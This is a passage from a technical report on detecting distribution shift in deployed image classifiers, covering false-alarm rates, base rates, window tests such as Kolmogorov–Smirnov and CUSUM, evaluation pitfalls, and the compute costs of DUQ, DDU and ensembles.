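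Even when the guarantee holds, it does not apply to each class separately. If half the familiar images get the label "cat" and half "lorry", a 5% rate could mean false alarms for 9% of the cats and 1% of the lorries. *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (2026), which uses Wi-Fi signals, therefore compares each score with the scores of examples given the same label. It also treats unusually low uncertainty as a warning, since a shift can make a network overconfident. However, it takes its reference scores from the training set, and held-out examples would be safer. Separate thresholds also need enough calibration images for every class.

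The false-alarm rate also gives no information about how many shifted images the detector will miss. Measuring that requires examples of a plausible shift.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are shifted, and the detector catches 60% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 60 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 555 |

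Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or about 11%, are real. If half the inputs were shifted, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Benchmarks often use similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so they can hide this problem.

Most alarms can be false even when the AUROC is high. If the scores of familiar and shifted inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.91. An AUROC of 0.979, which DDU reached on SVHN, would raise the share of real alarms only to about 15% at the same false-alarm rate. Even if the detector caught every shifted input, only 100 of 595 alarms, or 17%, would be real.

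A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more shifted inputs. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.91, half the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is about 0.14%, but at that rate it catches only 13 or 14 of the 100 shifted inputs. A rate this low is also hard to set accurately. With 10,000 calibration images, the standard deviation of the actual rate is about 27% of the intended rate.

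Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of shifted images at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one scores 82% of shifted images above every familiar image, and scores the other 18% no differently from familiar images. Its AUROC is 0.82 + 0.09 = 0.91, and it catches about 83% of shifted images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Another scores every shifted image above 91% of the familiar images but below the remaining 9%. Its AUROC is also 0.91, but it catches no shifted images at that rate. Users should therefore measure the share of shifted images caught at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

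If images arrive in batches, a user can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level $q$. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this with their p-values, on average over calibration sets. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the images with the $k$ smallest p-values. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.001, so for a batch of 1,000 and $q = 0.1$ the procedure flags either no images or at least ten. With 9,999 calibration images, it can flag a single image.

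### Monitoring a window of inputs

When a shift affects many inputs, a user can compare a whole window of recent scores with a reference set of familiar ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding, over all possible cut-offs, the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that lie below the cut-off. With $m$ reference scores and $n$ scores in the window, chance alone produces a gap larger than

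$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

in about 5% of windows.

Suppose 70% of 5,000 reference scores are below 0.4, but only 50% of the 100 scores in the latest window are. The gap is 0.20 and the limit is 0.137, so the test raises an alarm. With a window of 20 scores, the limit would be 0.30, and the same gap would not raise an alarm. With a window of 1,000, the limit would be 0.047.

This test does not solve the earlier base-rate problem. If 1% of the inputs are shifted, the share of scores below any cut-off can change by at most 0.01. The window would need about 18,500 inputs to detect this change, even with unlimited reference scores and a perfect detector. Rare shifts therefore require scoring individual images, while window tests are better for changes that affect much of the stream.

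In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared many ways to test windows of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for distribution shift. The most successful method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of a classifier's ten softmax probabilities. They ran each test at a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. The table gives the share of shifts that this method detected.

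| Images in the window | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts | 10% of images altered | All images altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 32% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 66% | 86% |

A test on one uncertainty score is simpler, but it can miss a change that the class probabilities would reveal. If the stream changes from mostly cats to mostly lorries and the network is equally confident about both, the entropy scores stay the same.

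Large windows also delay the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) generally found better detection with larger windows on satellite and aerial images, although the gain varied between methods. It measured computing time but not the time needed to fill a window, which depends on the application. A camera that takes one picture a minute fills a window of 16 pictures in 16 minutes, but needs almost 17 hours to fill a window of 1,000.

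Repeated testing creates more false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent windows tested at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of at least one alarm. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors decisions made by language models, sets its alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of entire streams without a shift raise an alarm. One of its detectors is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small but persistent changes:

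$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest score, measured in standard deviations from its usual average, and $k$ is a small allowance subtracted from each score. If $k$ is 0.25 and a shift raises the scores by 0.5 standard deviations, the running sum grows by about 0.25 per image and passes an alarm level of 10 after roughly 40 images.

The reference scores should stay fixed during monitoring. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes its reference set before monitoring begins because its sequential tests require a fixed set. Continually adding new scores could also hide a gradual shift, because the reference set could drift along with it. Combining the p-values of the images in a window causes a different problem, because these p-values all depend on the same calibration images. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's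 method, a standard way to combine p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% if the window has three times as many images as the calibration set.

An alarm can be correct even when the shift is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on another. Their method detected the change, but the classifier remained accurate. To check for harm, they suggest training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then labelling the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful.

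Newer methods monitor harm to the model's performance more directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to check for falling performance, which suits users who cannot label new inputs quickly.

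### Mistakes that inflate test results

A detector can look much better in a test than in use, for example when it has been tuned on the same shifted images that appear in the test. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 results will then average about 0.919. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that, with enough access to the unfamiliar images, one could simply train a classifier to recognise them. A fair test needs a shifted dataset that was not used to make any choices about the detector.

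Batch normalisation that uses the test batch's averages also makes a test too easy. A researcher can check for this by scoring the same image alone and in several batches. The score should not change beyond rounding error.

Another common cause is preprocessing the two datasets differently. Differences in pixel scaling, resizing or file compression can make the unfamiliar images easy to detect. One check is to run some familiar images through the unfamiliar dataset's entire preprocessing pipeline. If their scores rise sharply, the detector is responding to the preprocessing.

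Tuning only on familiar data avoids the first mistake, but the improvements may disappear after a shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods that predict a range for a number, such as the strength of concrete. Each range should contain the true value 95% of the time. They used seven datasets and three levels of shift:

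- With no shift, the test data came from the same conditions as the training data.
- Under soft shift, the test data favoured one end of a variable such as air temperature but still overlapped with the training data.
- Under hard shift, the test data came from new conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training set or an engine fault that the model had never seen.

On familiar data, the ranges given by methods calibrated on held-out examples contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always gave a range fell to between 40% and 75%. Improvements on familiar validation data predicted improvements with no shift and under soft shift, but their rank correlation with improvements under hard shift was only 0.04. For one type of model, a setting chosen on familiar data changed coverage under hard shift by up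 to 47 percentage points, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

This regression study did not use DUQ, DDU or images, so it does not directly test the detectors in this report. It still gives reason to doubt that settings tuned on familiar images will carry over the way DUQ's penalty weight did from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Lawal and colleagues also kept all the records from each engine on the same side of every data split. The equivalent for a camera system would be to split by camera or by day.

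### Training time, speed and memory

Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed DUQ in 2020 on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The last column shows their times multiplied by 75, the number of passes through the training data they used for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Seconds per pass | Minutes for 75 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 21 | 26 |
| DUQ without penalty | 27 | 34 |
| DUQ with penalty | 103 | 129 |
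| Ensemble of five | 105 | 131 |

Training DUQ with its gradient penalty takes as much computation as training an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and the ensemble's networks can train at the same time on separate machines. DUQ saves time only when making predictions, where it was 25% slower than one softmax network but about four times faster than the ensemble.

Postels and colleagues later measured the time per CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-50 on a faster card, a V100. They did not time an ensemble, so the ensemble row lists the softmax times multiplied by five.

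| Method | Training, milliseconds | Use, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble of five | 5.70 | 1.80 |

DDU took about twice as long to train as the softmax network, probably because of spectral normalisation. Fitting its Gaussians adds little time, since one pass over 50,000 training images takes 18 seconds at 0.36 milliseconds per image. If each image has 640 features, storing them all in single precision takes 128 megabytes, and the program can delete them after the fit.

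DDU must store one mean and one covariance matrix per class. With 640 features, that is about 1.6 megabytes per class, or 16 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 164 for CIFAR-100. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights and takes up 146 megabytes, so on CIFAR-100 the Gaussians need more space than the network. An ensemble of five such networks needs 730 megabytes. On ImageNet, separate covariance matrices for a ResNet-50 take up about 17 gigabytes, far more than five copies of the network.

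DUQ's class matrices take up about 10 megabytes for ten classes with 512 features, but its gradient penalty needs extra memory during training. Postels and colleagues estimate that this extra memory grows with both the network's size and the batch size, whereas the extra memory for spectral normalisation grows only with the network's size.

The time people spend checking alarms can matter far more than computing time. At 30 seconds each, the 555 alarms in the earlier example take 4.6 hours to check. At the speeds in the table, an ensemble of five needs only about 14 seconds more than a single network to process all 10,000 images. If it lowered the false-alarm rate by one percentage point without missing more shifts, it would save about 50 minutes of checking. But a car that must process each video frame within a few milliseconds may not have time to run five networks, so a single-network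 method is more attractive there.

### Which score to try first

The best score depends on the task, as Hofman and colleagues found on ImageNet. The table leaves out DUQ because it often did worse than softmax entropy on near OOD images and takes about as much computation to train as an ensemble.

| Task | Scores to try first | Test before relying on them |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting images from another dataset, with few training classes | DDU density; ensemble predictive entropy | Measure the share caught at the chosen false-alarm rate, on a dataset not used for tuning |
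| Detecting new classes among hundreds of similar ones | Softmax entropy with temperature scaling; ensemble predictive entropy | Leave some classes out of training and check whether the score flags them |
| Detecting unfamiliar images when many familiar ones are ambiguous | DDU density; ensemble mutual information | Check that ambiguous familiar images raise few alarms |
| Detecting corrupted images | Ensemble predictive entropy; softmax entropy; DDU density if there are few classes | Test each likely corruption separately, at several severities |
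| Ranking errors after a shift | Ensemble predictive entropy; softmax entropy | Compute the AUROC on shifted images alone, and the accuracy of the accepted answers |
| Detecting gradual change in a stream | Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities or softmax entropy | Replay streams without a shift to count false alarms, then add a gradual shift and measure the delay |
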